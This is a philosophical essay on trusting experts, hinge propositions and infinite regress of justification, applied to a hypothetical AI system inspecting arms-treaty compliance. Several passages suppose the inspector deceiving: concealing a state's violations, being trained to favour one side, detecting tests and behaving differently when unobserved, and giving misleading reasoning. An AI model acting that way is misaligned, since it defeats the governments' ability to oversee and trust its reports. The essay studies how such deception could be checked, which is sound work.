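Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Novices cannot mark an expert's past answers without knowing the right ones, but they may learn the right ones later. In Goldman's terms, a statement that is esoteric to someone can become exoteric when their position changes. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only have guessed whether this was true, but anyone standing in the street in Santa Fe on that day will know.

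A novice can therefore check an expert's esoteric claim once it becomes exoteric. If the expert's claims keep turning out to be true, the novice can infer that the expert has some special information or method, without learning what it is. Similarly, people who cannot say what is wrong with an air-conditioning system can see that it runs again after an engineer works on it.

Lucky guesses are a worry when a question has only two possible answers. But a doctor who finds the right drug among tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed, and so are the engineers who worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon. Some of the AI inspector's reports are much easier to get right by luck than others. If neither state cheats for five years, a system that always reports compliance will have a perfect record, even if it cannot detect cheating. But a system that gives the location of an undeclared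 site, which inspectors then find there, is unlikely to have guessed right.

Once novices have verified a few experts, they can extend their trust to people whom those experts trained, who probably have similar skills, and to other experts whom they appraise favourably. This gives reductionists an answer to the regress. A patient may trust a doctor because of a diploma, and the diploma because of the medical school, but the school's reputation can rest on recoveries that ordinary people saw. The chain then ends in perception and memory, which a determined sceptic will also question, rather than in another person's word.

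Goldman does not claim that novices can always do this. Jurors, for example, cannot collect the track records of the expert witnesses they hear. He calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom", which is about right, because he has shown that trust in experts need not be blind, but many people who trust an expert have never traced the chain back to anything they saw themselves.

### The five sources and the AI inspector

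Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that Goldman's problem has a close counterpart for AI. The philosopher Rico Hauswald calls the question of how laypeople should choose between competing systems the "subject/2-AI" problem. The two governments would face it if each supplied its own system and only one system reported a violation.

The systems could supply arguments. The case for a violation at a particular building is partly exoteric, because analysts can look at the picture, but the case for compliance is almost all esoteric. A system's description of its own reasoning may also be inaccurate. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite research showing that the "chain of thought", the working a language model writes out, can be a plausible explanation for a predetermined answer. *When Reasoning looks like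 Hidden Understanding* (2026) links this displayed working to a tendency to see AI as intellectually superior and defer to it. Good arguments are therefore weaker evidence of expertise in AI systems than in people. They would be slightly stronger evidence if the other government's system had tried and failed to rebut the report.

Agreement is easy to obtain, since the governments can give the same data to several systems. But Marchal and colleagues warn that systems trained on overlapping data for similar objectives may converge, so several could make the same mistake.

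Outside experts already appraise current AI systems, but these systems have no equivalent yet of a medical degree. Marchal and colleagues propose that experts supervise evaluations and agree on a threshold of competence in each field before developers deploy systems widely. Medical examiners know medicine and can ask candidates to explain their methods, whereas the examiners of an AI system can mark its answers but know much less about how it reached them.

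Evidence about interests is available for the people who built the system, as it is for a drug company. It will probably not reassure the governments, because any company capable of building such a system answers to the state where it is based. Evidence about the system itself is harder to find. Lange (2025) suggests in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. But training may give a system something that works like an interest. According to Marchal and colleagues, present systems pursue accuracy largely as a means to something else, such as satisfying a reward signal in training. A novice can look up who paid an oncologist, but not what training has disposed a system to do.

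A track record is the most promising of the five, although the inspector's reports are harder to check than predictions of an eclipse. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day, but a hidden launcher may never be found, so a false report of compliance may never be exposed. Each government can get round part of this difficulty because it already knows what is on its own territory, which makes statements about those sites exoteric for it, though they are esoteric for its rival. It could secretly hide mock launchers in a forest and see whether the system finds them. It could also wait until the system has given its count of loaded silos and then open the doors to check.

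Such tests are possible with present systems, and a government that runs its own does not have to rely on a joint panel. The tests directly measure how well the system overcomes that government's methods of concealment. They provide less evidence about how well it would overcome the rival's methods, and they are evidence of honesty only if the system behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

### When to defer to an AI

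Even if the governments have good evidence of this kind, they still have to decide how much of their own judgement to give up. One answer, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the output of a recognised AI authority should replace the user's own reasons altogether. The argument for it starts from the authority's better track record. Suppose, for illustration, that the system judges 95 of 100 sites correctly, a government's analysts judge 80 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If they judge only whether each site breaks the agreement, they will disagree on 23 sites, and the system will be right on 19 of those. Analysts who overrule the system based on their own reading of the same images will therefore usually replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

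Lange rejects preemptionism because even a very reliable authority may have missed something that the user knows. He thinks the danger is greater with AI, since a system with an impressive record and opaque workings can easily give users the impression that it has already taken everything into account. He prefers a total evidence view, on which the system's output is one weighty reason among others. Users should defer by default but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

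- the question falls outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

If an informant tells a government about a tunnel that no satellite could have seen, the last condition applies, and the government would be foolish to ignore the informant because the system has a good record. The figures above do not count against this, because they concern people who read the same images less well than the system, not people with extra information. Staying alert also has some experimental support. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning.

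In 2025, Lange thought few systems would easily qualify for default deference. He required sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. The closest examples he gave were narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation. AI systems have become much more capable since then, but greater capability does not by itself provide those checks.

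*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* focuses instead on what a system must offer a particular user. It sets three conditions, and a high score on one cannot make up for failure on another. Under *epistemic humility*, a system must make clear where its competence ends and keep doing so when the user presses it. The paper's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which two American lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned the decisions, one of the lawyers relied on ChatGPT itself to check whether they were real, and it said that they were. An AI inspector would satisfy this condition if it reported that cloud had hidden a site for a month and did not change its answer when an impatient minister pressed it.

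*Epistemic access* requires that users can inspect and contest the basis of an output. The paper cites an evaluation of three commercial legal research tools that gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, even though they linked their answers to sources. Some answers cited real cases that did not support the claim. This requirement is a problem for the two governments because they chose a machine that gives only a verdict, without the evidence for it, which leaves them very little to inspect.

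The third condition, *resistance to epistemic injustice*, concerns the weight the system gives to different people's knowledge and needs. In the medical benchmark IatroBench, five AI models gave more complete guidance on the same clinical facts when the question seemed to come from a physician rather than a patient. An inspector that adjusted its reports to its audience in this way would be useless to at least one of the governments.

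### The evaluator these accounts assume

These proposals are better guides than a default right to believe, but each needs someone to certify that a system meets its conditions. Lange writes of a "validated domain", demonstrated reliability and continuous audit without saying who should validate or audit, or why users should trust them. This may not matter much for a hospital, which can rely on regulators it already trusts, but rival governments have no such regulator in common.

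*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* assumes the system's basic accuracy and leaves evaluators to decide how much humility or access is enough. Where a developer cannot disclose how a system works, the paper allows alternative audits, ways to contest the output, or summaries of the evidence. For the two governments, an audit would probably mean showing the secret evidence to a third party both trust.

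Having another AI do the evaluation would not remove the difficulty. IatroBench had both physicians and an AI judge assess the models' answers. Of the answers that physicians rated as harmful because they withheld necessary help, the AI judge gave 73% a score of zero for that kind of harm. This result should worry anyone who wants one AI system to check another's treaty reports, because the failure that most concerns a government is also an omission.

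Marchal and colleagues want systems to leave an audit trail that sets out the evidence for each claim and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. They accept that if AI comes to know more than people in some field, evaluators will have to judge the process rather than mark the answers, looking at its plausibility, testability and internal consistency. Plausibility and consistency are weak evidence of honesty, because a competent liar would supply both. Testability is more useful, because a testable claim may become exoteric, meaning that non-experts can check it.

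The governments could test the evaluators in the same way. Each could conceal several mock violations, give the joint panel the data, and see whether the panel notices which violations the system failed to report. A panel that passed would have earned some trust from people with no expertise in AI, but only for the kinds of concealment the governments had thought to try.

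## The view that some assumptions may be accepted without evidence

When a government hides mock launchers in a forest to test the AI system, it assumes that its maps are right and that its officers remember where they put the launchers. It could check the maps, but only by taking something else for granted. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought all inquiry works this way. In *On Certainty*, which collects his last notes, he observes that people check the story of Napoleon but not whether all the reports about him rest on illusion or forgery. He also observes that experimenters may doubt many things, but not that the apparatus in front of them exists.

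Wittgenstein compared these undoubted assumptions to the hinges of a door: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He argued that people can test one thing only by leaving others untested, which is a limit in principle and not just a result of being unable to investigate everything. Philosophers now call such assumptions hinge propositions. Ohlhorst defines them in *Trust Responsibly* (2024) as propositions that a person cannot support without circular reasoning. One example is that everybody has parents, which almost any fact about a person's life presupposes. He also includes the assumption that timetables are a reliable guide to train departures, although a person could check this by watching trains depart.

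The philosopher Crispin Wright has tried to show that people have a right to take some things for granted, which does not follow from Wittgenstein's claim that they must.

### No evidence and no warrant

Wright sets out his argument in *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), a two-part work in which Martin Davies replies to him. Warrant is whatever makes it rational to accept something. Wright calls a proposition a cornerstone for an area of thought if people who lacked warrant for it could not rationally claim warrant for any belief in that area. Sceptics pick a cornerstone, such as the proposition that one is not dreaming, and argue that nobody has warrant for it.

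One of their arguments compares testing whether one is awake to measuring a desk. Someone who measures the edge of a desk as 1.75 metres cannot have better grounds for that figure than for thinking that the tape was accurate and that they used it properly. Similarly, a test to show that someone is awake is only as good as their grounds for thinking that they carried it out rather than dreamed it. So nobody can get evidence that they are awake unless they already have warrant for thinking so.

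The other argument has three steps, which Wright labels I, II and III:

- I: It seems to someone in every way as if they have two hands.
- II: They have two hands.
- III: There is a material world.

The experience in I is a good reason to believe II only if III is already acceptable. But the only way to get evidence for III seems to be to infer it from facts like II, so the reasoning is circular. Wright finds the same pattern when people infer other people's thoughts from their behaviour, the past from apparent memories, and laws of nature from samples. The governments reason in a similar way. The system reports that both states complied (I), and the governments infer that both did (II), but the inference is good only if the system is honest (III).

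Wright accepts most of this argument, but he objects that it shows, at most, that nobody can get *evidence* for a cornerstone. The sceptical conclusion requires that nobody has *warrant* of any kind, so it does not follow if people can be entitled to accept some things without evidence. Wright's entitlement covers the assumptions behind an inquiry, whereas the entitlement in Burge's Acceptance Principle covers what a speaker says. Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, warn against citing the two as one project.

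Wright grants, for the sake of argument, that belief requires evidence, so he describes entitlement as a right to trust, and this trust has to exclude doubt. In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014), he imagines someone who no longer has any view about whether a tape measure is accurate. They may use its readings as a working assumption, but they would be irrational to believe them just because no other tape is available. A government could likewise sign the agreement as a gamble while keeping an open mind about the AI system, but it could not then rationally believe the system's reports.

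### When an assumption needs no evidence

Wright describes several kinds of entitlement. The most relevant here is the entitlement of cognitive project. A cognitive project is a question together with a way of answering it, such as counting the books on a shelf to find out how many there are. Someone who counts 26 assumes that their eyes and memory are working and that no books appeared or vanished during the count. They could have their eyes tested, but they would then have to assume that they could read the optician's report. Wright concludes that a responsible inquirer cannot have a duty to check every assumption, because nobody could ever finish. People are entitled to trust an assumption that their project depends on if it meets two conditions:

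- they have no sufficient reason to believe that it is false;
- any attempt to justify it would rest on further assumptions that are no more secure, and so on without limit.

He adds that the project must be worth the risk, meaning that people need to carry it out or would at least be no worse off if it failed than if they had never tried. He illustrates a related kind of entitlement with a starving Robinson Crusoe, who finds only strange fruit on his island. Crusoe has no evidence that it is edible, but he should eat it, since poison would be no worse for him than starvation.

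The conditions are meant to exclude superstition. Someone who rolls dice to predict the winners at Newmarket racecourse assumes that the method works, but could easily collect evidence against it using much safer assumptions. However, critics think the conditions allow too many assumptions. Graham and Pedersen report that Wright can exclude the obvious example, a crystal ball, because people can check its predictions by other means. They add that one can construct other unwelcome cases that meet both conditions. Wright says that distinguishing entitlements from prejudices is perhaps the biggest challenge his theory still faces.

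Ohlhorst suggests that people are entitled only to the hinges they need to exercise intellectual virtues, meaning reliable abilities and good habits of inquiry. This restriction may well exclude crystal balls. It is less useful to the two governments, because they are still trying to decide whether relying on the AI system is a good habit of inquiry.

### "Our test equipment is not compromised"

Wright lists the reliability of instruments among the things an inquiry takes for granted, so assuming it looks like a good candidate for an entitlement. A school laboratory that buys a thermometer from an ordinary supplier has no reason to think it faulty. But each government knows that the other would gain by tampering with the equipment that tests the AI system.

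Wright requires that there be no sufficient reason to think the assumption false. Read literally, this requirement may be met even when someone has a motive for tampering, since a motive is hardly a sufficient reason to believe that anyone has tampered. One of Wright's own examples shows that the literal reading is too lenient. Suppose a country holds practice elections as often as other countries hold fire drills, and a visitor sees Jones put a cross on what looks like a ballot paper. The visitor has no sufficient reason to believe that this is a drill, but also no reason to think that Jones has voted rather than taken part in one. Davies says that the visitor would need to earn the assumption that the election is real, whereas a visitor to a country without drills probably would not. Wright also suggests in passing a stricter rule, that a result is no more secure than any assumption about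 which there is a specific reason for misgiving. Under that rule, the rival's motive and opportunity are enough to remove the entitlement.

The philosopher James Pryor holds that people need no warrant for such background assumptions, as long as they have no reason to doubt them. Wright thinks this fits how small children learn from their senses. But he argues that adults who claim to know something cannot say they have no view when asked whether their eyes are working. Each government has already asked whether the test equipment is sound, so it needs an answer.

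Each government may also have safer ways to check. It could rerun the tests on its own domestic chips, which it has more reason to trust, or give the scoring software answers it knows are wrong and see whether the software marks them wrong. As long as such checks are available, Wright's requirement that every check rest on equally insecure assumptions is not met, and a government that skips them is merely careless.

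These checks eventually rest on unchecked assumptions. The engineers who repeat the tests must assume that they are reading the screen correctly and remember the previous result, and they could check this only by using their eyes and memories again. They have no special reason to doubt either. Wright's entitlement plausibly applies here, and it partly answers Sextus's objection that an opponent has an equal right to assume the opposite, because a rival who assumed that nobody's eyes or memory work could not inspect anything. But the entitlement does not cover the chip factory, which is what worried the governments.

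### "This AI is not deceiving us"

When a government reads the system's reports to learn whether its rival complied, it assumes the system is honest. Wright gives the example of someone who asks Smith the time and relies on him to answer truthfully. But when the governments test whether the system is honest, they cannot be entitled to assume that it is. The testers could still make this assumption without noticing, for example if they asked the system to explain its reports and accepted the explanation without checking it.

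The governments have grounds for suspicion here too, because someone may have trained the system to favour one side. They also have safer checks than trusting what the system reports. A government that hides mock launchers to test the system relies on knowledge of its own territory, which is much more secure than the assumption that the system is honest. For now, then, that assumption fails Wright's test much as the dice do.

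A more capable system might meet both of Wright's conditions. Suppose a system could always tell when people were testing it. Every available check would then have to assume that the system behaved the same way when unobserved, and that assumption would be no more secure than the assumption that the system was honest. Suppose too that nobody had found any reason for suspicion, perhaps because the system was good at leaving none. The governments would then seem entitled to trust the system *because* they could not check it, which cannot be right.

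Wright's best defence is that he requires the project to be worth the risk. Crusoe loses nothing by eating the fruit, but a government that trusts a deceitful inspector may dismantle its launchers while its rival hides some, which could be worse than having no agreement. The government can also refuse to sign, so it isn't forced to rely on the inspector the way people are forced to rely on their eyes and memory.

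Duncan Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins object that Wright gives people a practical reason to proceed but no reason to think that their assumptions are true. Wright replies that it is incoherent to demand evidence for everything, since people can weigh evidence only if they already accept something without it. This is a good defence of trusting perception and memory, which every inquiry needs. It does not justify trusting an AI inspector without evidence, because people can inquire into almost anything without such an inspector.

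### Leaching and alchemy

Even where the entitlement holds, it may not do what Wright wants. One reason is a problem he calls leaching, which he compares to rising damp. Accepting a cornerstone assumption without evidence is risky, and the risk seems to pass to every belief that relies on it. If people merely trust the cornerstone, it is unclear how they can do more than trust those beliefs. This is a problem because people are supposed to *know* that they have hands, and knowledge is supposed to be safe from such risk.

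Wright replied in 2004 that the risk passes to a person's claim to have good evidence for an ordinary belief, not to the belief itself. If there is a material world and someone's eyes are working, they have good evidence that they have hands, but they may know this without knowing that they know it. This position is reasonable for someone looking at their hands, but it is awkward for a minister who has to assure a parliament that the rival is complying, because the minister must claim that the evidence is good, and Wright concedes that the risk affects that claim.

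Davies named the reverse problem alchemy. Someone who trusts that there is a material world looks at their hands, believes they have hands, and infers that there is a material world. They seem to have turned mere trust into justified belief without investigating anything new. A government would do the same if it trusted the system, believed its report of compliance, and then counted that report as one the system got right. This is close to bootstrapping, in which a source's record of reliability consists of its own output.

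Wright first answered that evidence for a belief does not extend to an assumption that the evidence itself depends on. Davies found this uncomfortable, because people who believe something and see what follows from it should normally believe that too. By 2014, partly in response to the philosopher Aidan McGlynn, Wright had accepted that the evidence does extend to the assumption, but he says that it cannot make the assumption more credible. On this view, visitors who see striped animals at a zoo may infer that these are not mules disguised as zebras, but they should be no more confident of that than they were before looking.

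### Leaching as a matter of probability

Moretti and Wright, in *Epistemic Entitlement, Epistemic Risk and Leaching* (2022), take up a stronger version of the leaching objection, which Moretti had developed from a theorem by Roger White. Their example is a demon that creates the illusion of a hand, but the theorem also fits the AI inspector. Let C be the claim that both states complied, R the system's report that they did, and D the possibility that a state cheated and the system is covering it up by reporting compliance. If D is true, the system is certain to make the report, and if C is true, D is false. White proved that if D has some chance of being true and the report was not certain in advance, then

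Pr(C | R) < Pr(not D).

The probability of compliance after the report is lower than the probability, before the report, that there was no cover-up. A cover-up guarantees the report, so getting the report makes a cover-up more likely. Compliance rules out a cover-up, so it cannot be more likely than the absence of one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government starts with these probabilities:

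| What happens | Probability beforehand | What the system reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both states comply | 80% | Compliance |
| A state cheats and the system exposes it | 15% | Violation |
| A state cheats and the system covers it up | 5% | Compliance |

The chance of a report of compliance is 85%. Once it arrives, the probability that both states complied rises from 80% to about 94% (80 divided by 85). This is a useful gain, but the government initially gave a higher probability, 95%, to there being no cover-up, and that has now fallen to about 94%. This supports Wright's answer to the alchemy problem, since the report has not made the assumption it relies on any more credible.

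It also undermines his first answer to leaching, because the risk now affects the belief that the states complied, not just the claim to know it. If a 5% chance of a cover-up were too high for justified belief, the 6% chance that the states did not comply would be too high as well.

Moretti and Wright offer two replies, both of which reject White's premise that the sceptical possibility has some chance of being true. People might be entitled to treat the cornerstone as certain and give it a probability of 1. Or they might be entitled to leave the sceptical possibility out of the calculation, as the physicists who detected gravitational waves ignored the idea that the Matrix had faked their data. Moretti and Wright prefer the second reply but do not commit themselves to it.

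Their reply shows that a believer in entitlement can consistently reject White's premise. It does much less to persuade a sceptic, who can point out that leaving a possibility out of a calculation does not make it less likely. Moretti and Wright answer that any assessment of the relevant risk should take account of all of a person's warrants, including those that do not consist of evidence, but this will convince only people who already think such warrants exist.

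The reply does not work for the AI inspector. If the government left out the 5% chance of a cover-up, it would become certain of compliance as soon as the report arrived, although its rival would be no less likely to have cheated. If it gave the inspector's honesty a probability of 1, nothing its own analysts found later could lower that figure under the usual rule for updating on evidence.

Moretti and Wright ask for less than this. They would let people ignore only sceptical possibilities that no investigation could rule out. They accept that nobody may ignore the plain possibility that the evidence is present but the belief is false. For the governments, that is the possibility that the system reports compliance when a state has cheated. Moretti and Wright would let people assign such a possibility a low probability based on ordinary background evidence. To do that, a government would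 need evidence of how often the system misses or conceals violations, such as its record with hidden mock launchers.

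## The view that a chain needs no secure first link

A government could use the system's record of finding hidden mock launchers to estimate how likely it is to miss a violation, provided that the test was sound. That depends on the people and equipment behind the test, whose reliability depends on further links in the chain. Hardwig, the reductionists and Wright all look for a proper place for such a chain to end, while coherentists and infinitists think it doesn't need one.

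### Coherentism and infinitism

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can never put the ship in dry dock and start again from the keel. Coherentists think that beliefs support one another in this way. Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out that a simple circle of argument, which is how textbooks often describe this view, is only the crudest form of such mutual support.

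Bertrand Russell raised the standard objection in 1906, that false claims can also be coherent. Bishop Stubbs died in his bed, but anyone can invent a set of claims that fit with his having been hanged for murder. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that the more coherent of two systems need not be the more probable one. This is a serious problem for the two governments, because an honest supplier and a careful saboteur would both produce test scores, factory records and computer logs that all agree.

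Peter Klein, the main defender of infinitism, starts from two principles of good reasoning, which rule out circular reasoning and arbitrary stopping points. Only an endless chain of new reasons satisfies both. One objection is that nobody has time to give infinitely many reasons. Klein replies that the reasons only have to be available, and that people need to give only as many as the situation requires. Ordinary things make them stop: "We get tired. We have to eat. We have satisfied the enquirers. We die."

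This fairly describes how most inquiries end. But it does not help two rivals much, since neither is easily satisfied, and it leaves open how much unexamined reasons could change the answer. Atkinson and Peijnenburg can be more exact about this because they treat support as probabilistic.

### The missing term

Their work grew out of an old dispute. In *Mind and the World-Order* (1929), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that knowledge of nature is only ever probable, but that a claim can be probable only if it ultimately rests on something certain. Suppose one claim is 90% probable given a second, the second is 90% probable given a third, and so on. Lewis multiplied these probabilities together. Ten of them give about 35%, and if the chain never reached a certainty, the product would fall to zero. Since it is absurd for every claim about nature to have a probability of zero, he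 concluded that something must be certain.

Russell independently used the same argument in *Human Knowledge* (1948). Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science who had corresponded with Lewis since 1930, saw the error in it. Multiplying the figures gives the probability that the first claim and its reason are both true. But the first claim may be true even if the reason is false, and that possibility adds to the claim's probability. For example, a snake may have escaped from the zoo even if the police message about it was a hoax.

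Reichenbach pointed this out to Russell in March 1949, and Russell admitted the mistake three weeks later. But when Reichenbach put the correction to Lewis at a meeting in 1951, Lewis replied that he still doubted whether an endless series of probabilities could converge to anything but zero, and he asked for a proof. He thought probabilities supported only by one another would "all fall flat". Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without answering him.

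### How the first link fades

Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the proof. Let q be a claim and A₁ a reason for it. Write a for the probability of q if A₁ is true, and b for the probability of q if A₁ is false. A₁ supports q as long as a is greater than b. The rule of total probability counts both of the ways in which q could be true:

P(q) = aP(A₁) + b(1 − P(A₁)) = b + (a − b)P(A₁).

Lewis and Russell had kept aP(A₁) and left out the rest. Now suppose that A₁ depends on a further reason, A₂, with the same values of a and b. Then P(A₁) = b + (a − b)P(A₂), and putting this into the first equation gives

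P(q) = b + b(a − b) + (a − b)²P(A₂).

After n links, the equation is

P(q) = b + b(a − b) + b(a − b)² + … + b(a − b)ⁿ⁻¹ + (a − b)ⁿP(Aₙ).

The probability of the end point, Aₙ, appears only in the last term. Unless a is 1 and b is 0, a − b is less than 1, so (a − b)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as the chain grows and the last term disappears. The other terms form a geometric series, which adds up to

b / (1 − a + b).

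With a = 3/4 and b = 3/8, the probability of q settles at 3/5. An endless chain can therefore give a claim a definite probability above zero, which Lewis doubted. With some exceptions, this also holds when a and b differ from link to link.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". They illustrate it with a bacterium named Barbara, whose species reproduces by division. A daughter has a certain trait 99% of the time if her mother has it and 4% of the time if her mother lacks it. With ten ancestors between Barbara and the first mother, Barbara's chance of having the trait is 91% if the first mother had it and 35% if she did not. With a hundred ancestors in between, it is about 80% either way. The first mother then makes little difference because the line has had many chances to lose or gain the trait.

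The example also suggests a reply to the objection that an endless chain has no source of justification. Suppose that Abby gets her bucket of water from Boris, who gets it from Chris, and so on without end. No water could ever reach the fire if buckets had no other way to get water. But if rain might fill a bucket anywhere along the line, Abby may well have water even though nobody stands at the lake. In the formula, b corresponds to the rain.

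Fading avoids the dilemma that a last link is either arbitrary or not really the last. People can justify stopping without justifying the last link, because nothing they could learn about it would change the answer by more than they care about. If they know a and b for each link so far, they can calculate the answer twice, first assuming the end point is certainly true and then assuming it is certainly false. The true figure must lie between the two results, and each further link narrows the gap. Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe this as a trade-off between the accuracy people want and the number of reasons they can handle.

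### A chain of checkers

To apply this to the two governments, let q be the claim that the AI inspector is sound, meaning both competent and honest. A₁ is the claim that the panel that tested it is sound, A₂ that whoever vetted the panel is sound, and so on. Suppose every check has produced a pass. Then a is the chance that something is sound if a sound checker passed it, and b is the chance that it is sound if an unsound checker passed it. A pass from a useless checker is no evidence, so in that case b equals the chance of soundness estimated without the check.

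Suppose that a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. Each link then passes on 0.7 of the end point's influence, so five links pass on 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If the governments learned that an end point they had thought corrupt was sound, the inspector's chance of being sound would rise by only 17 percentage points, from 55% to 72%. The table compares the end point's influence in this chain and two others, measured in the same way.

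| Chain | a | b | Influence after 5 links | Influence after 10 links | Where the inspector's chance of being sound settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.9 | 0.2 | 17 points | 3 points | 67% |
| Near-perfect | 0.999 | 0.001 | 99 points | 98 points | 50% |
| No soundness without a sound checker | 0.9 | 0 | 59 points | 35 points | 0% |

A security engineer would want the near-perfect chain, but its end point's influence hardly fades, because the links pass on corruption as reliably as soundness. Halving that influence would take almost 350 links. Nobody would want a chain that long, because the inspector would have at most a 75% chance of being sound, even with a perfect end point.

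In the last chain, a bad checker guarantees a bad system. This could happen if anyone able to corrupt the test software would always plant a flaw in the inspector too. The term that Lewis left out is then zero, so his multiplication is correct. After ten links, the inspector has a 35% chance of being sound, even if the end point is certainly sound. The end point's influence shrinks here too, but only because the inspector's chance of being sound shrinks. Whatever chance remains still comes from the end point, so halving the end point's probability would halve the inspector's. Atkinson and Peijnenburg mention Dennis Dieks's suggestion that Lewis may have had only chains like this in mind, but they doubt it because Lewis had plenty of opportunities to say so.

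If an end point's influence fades, the target's probability will therefore fall too unless the target could well be sound without the check. A school thermometer could well be, since most thermometers work whether or not anyone competent tested them. The inspector is much less likely to be sound without the check, because a rival who managed to corrupt the checkers would probably have tried to corrupt the inspector too.

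Fading also does not guarantee that the resulting probability is high. Few governments would dismantle launchers on a 67% chance that the inspector is sound. For the figure to settle at 95% or more, b must be at least 19 times as large as 1 − a. For example, if 1% of the systems that sound checkers pass are bad, at least 19% of those that unsound checkers pass must be good. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that justification requires something more than this kind of support, though they do not claim to know what.

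The formula also gives a practical reason to keep chains short. In the loose chain, the inspector has a 90% chance of being sound if a perfectly sound end point checks it directly, but only a 72% chance if that end point is five links away. A government that has found a checker it can trust should therefore have that checker examine the inspector directly rather than vet people further back in the chain.

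### The exceptional class

In some endless chains, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg call the exceptional class, the end point's influence never fades completely. If a and b are the same at every link, the only exceptional chain is the one in which a is 1 and b is 0. The third chain in the table is therefore not exceptional, even though its target depends entirely on the end point. In all other exceptional chains, the links get closer to perfect the further back they lie. Both 1 − a and b must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the link's position in the chain.

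In one of their examples, the first link has a = 11/12 and b = 1/6, the second has a = 35/36 and b = 1/12, and later links are tighter still. The end point keeps at least half its influence however long this chain becomes. The target's probability approaches 3/8 plus half the probability of the end point, so without knowing the end point, we can say only that this limit lies between 37.5% and 87.5%.

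A chain in which each reason logically guarantees the next claim also belongs to the exceptional class, so fading does not weaken Aristotle's argument that strict proofs need a starting point. The exceptional class may also matter to engineers, who try to make the deepest layers of a system the most reliable. Real systems have finitely many layers, so the mathematical definition does not strictly apply to them, but over ten links the difference between an exceptional chain and a near-perfect one matters little in practice.

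### Where the probabilities come from

The formula needs values for the conditional probabilities a and b. Nicholas Rescher objects that a conditional probability is by definition a ratio of two unconditional ones, so nobody could know it without already knowing them. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that it is equally legitimate to take conditional probabilities as basic, as Rudolf Carnap and Karl Popper did. In practice, people often find them by counting. Biologists can count how many daughters of mothers with the trait have it themselves, without tracing any family back to its origin. A fairy tale about an inherited power to turn princes into frogs might have the same mathematical structure, but there are no data from which to find its conditional probabilities.

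Counting also answers the objection that if one endless chain could support a claim, another could support its denial. John Post showed how to build such rival chains out of logical implications, which revives Sextus's complaint that an opponent may always assume the opposite. Measured probabilities can't support both sides in this way, because if a claim has a probability of 80%, its denial has a probability of 20%.

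Checkers are much harder to count than bacteria. To measure a, the governments would need cases where they knew by some other means that the checker was sound, and whether the system it passed was sound too. To measure b, they would need a sample of corrupt checkers, but people who successfully corrupt a checker do not report it. The answer is also sensitive to b. If b is 0.05 rather than 0.2, the loose chain settles at 33% instead of 67%. The governments could stage corrupt checks as an experiment, but they would then depend on whoever ran it and on the assumption that a real saboteur would behave the same way.

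*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that the bacteria are not an example of justification by an endless chain. In the version it discusses, a daughter has a 99% chance of carrying a mutation if her mother carries it and a 2% chance otherwise. Anyone who knows this can deduce in a few lines that a bacterium alive today has a two-thirds chance of carrying it. The deduction starts from one general premise about mothers and daughters, which itself needs ordinary support. If people instead tried to base the claim about the daughter on a claim about her mother, that claim on one about her grandmother, and so on, each claim would still need support from the next. So a foundationalist can accept all the mathematics. *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* similarly argues that Atkinson and Peijnenburg fail to address the traditional regress problem.

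Atkinson and Peijnenburg anticipated part of this objection. They do not mind if someone calls the conditional probabilities a new kind of foundation, but they think it is an unusual one. A traditional foundation is a claim that something is the case, whereas a conditional probability gives only the likelihood of one thing if another is the case.

The critics seem to be right that the regress has only moved. When the governments stop checking their estimates of a and b, their trust in those estimates is terminal trust. But this may be a better place to stop, because with good figures for how often faults pass from one link to the next, a government could reach a conclusion about the inspector without knowing anything about the last factory in the chain.

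Another objection is that calculating a probability is different from having reasons. Adam Podlaskowski and Joshua Smith imagine Carl, who can calculate the probabilities for any chain but cannot understand some of the claims in it. Carl is surely not justified in believing the conclusion, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree. They think people must grasp the reasons they rely on and have some idea of how much those reasons contribute. They add that a few reasons are often enough, because the rest of the chain could change the answer only slightly. An official who put figures for a and b into the formula without knowing what the checkers actually did would be in Carl's position.

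### Loops and networks

The same mathematics applies to the coherentist's circle. If a chain of three or more links closes on itself and every link has the same a and b, the probability of each claim is again b / (1 − a + b), however long the loop. If three AI systems checked one another in a ring, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, each would have a 67% chance of being sound. This makes a loop less absurd than Sextus thought. But the ring does not determine a and b, so the governments would still have to find them by examining the systems from outside.

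Most claims rest on more than one reason, so Atkinson and Peijnenburg extend their result to networks in which each claim has two supports, each of those has two more, and so on. They assume that the supports are independent, that both supports of a claim are equally probable, and that the conditional probabilities are the same at every level. Under these assumptions, the step from one level to the next has the same form as the rule that generates the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. They use known facts about this rule to prove that the probabilities converge and that the influence of the end points fades. They expect broadly similar results without the three assumptions, though the calculations become much harder.

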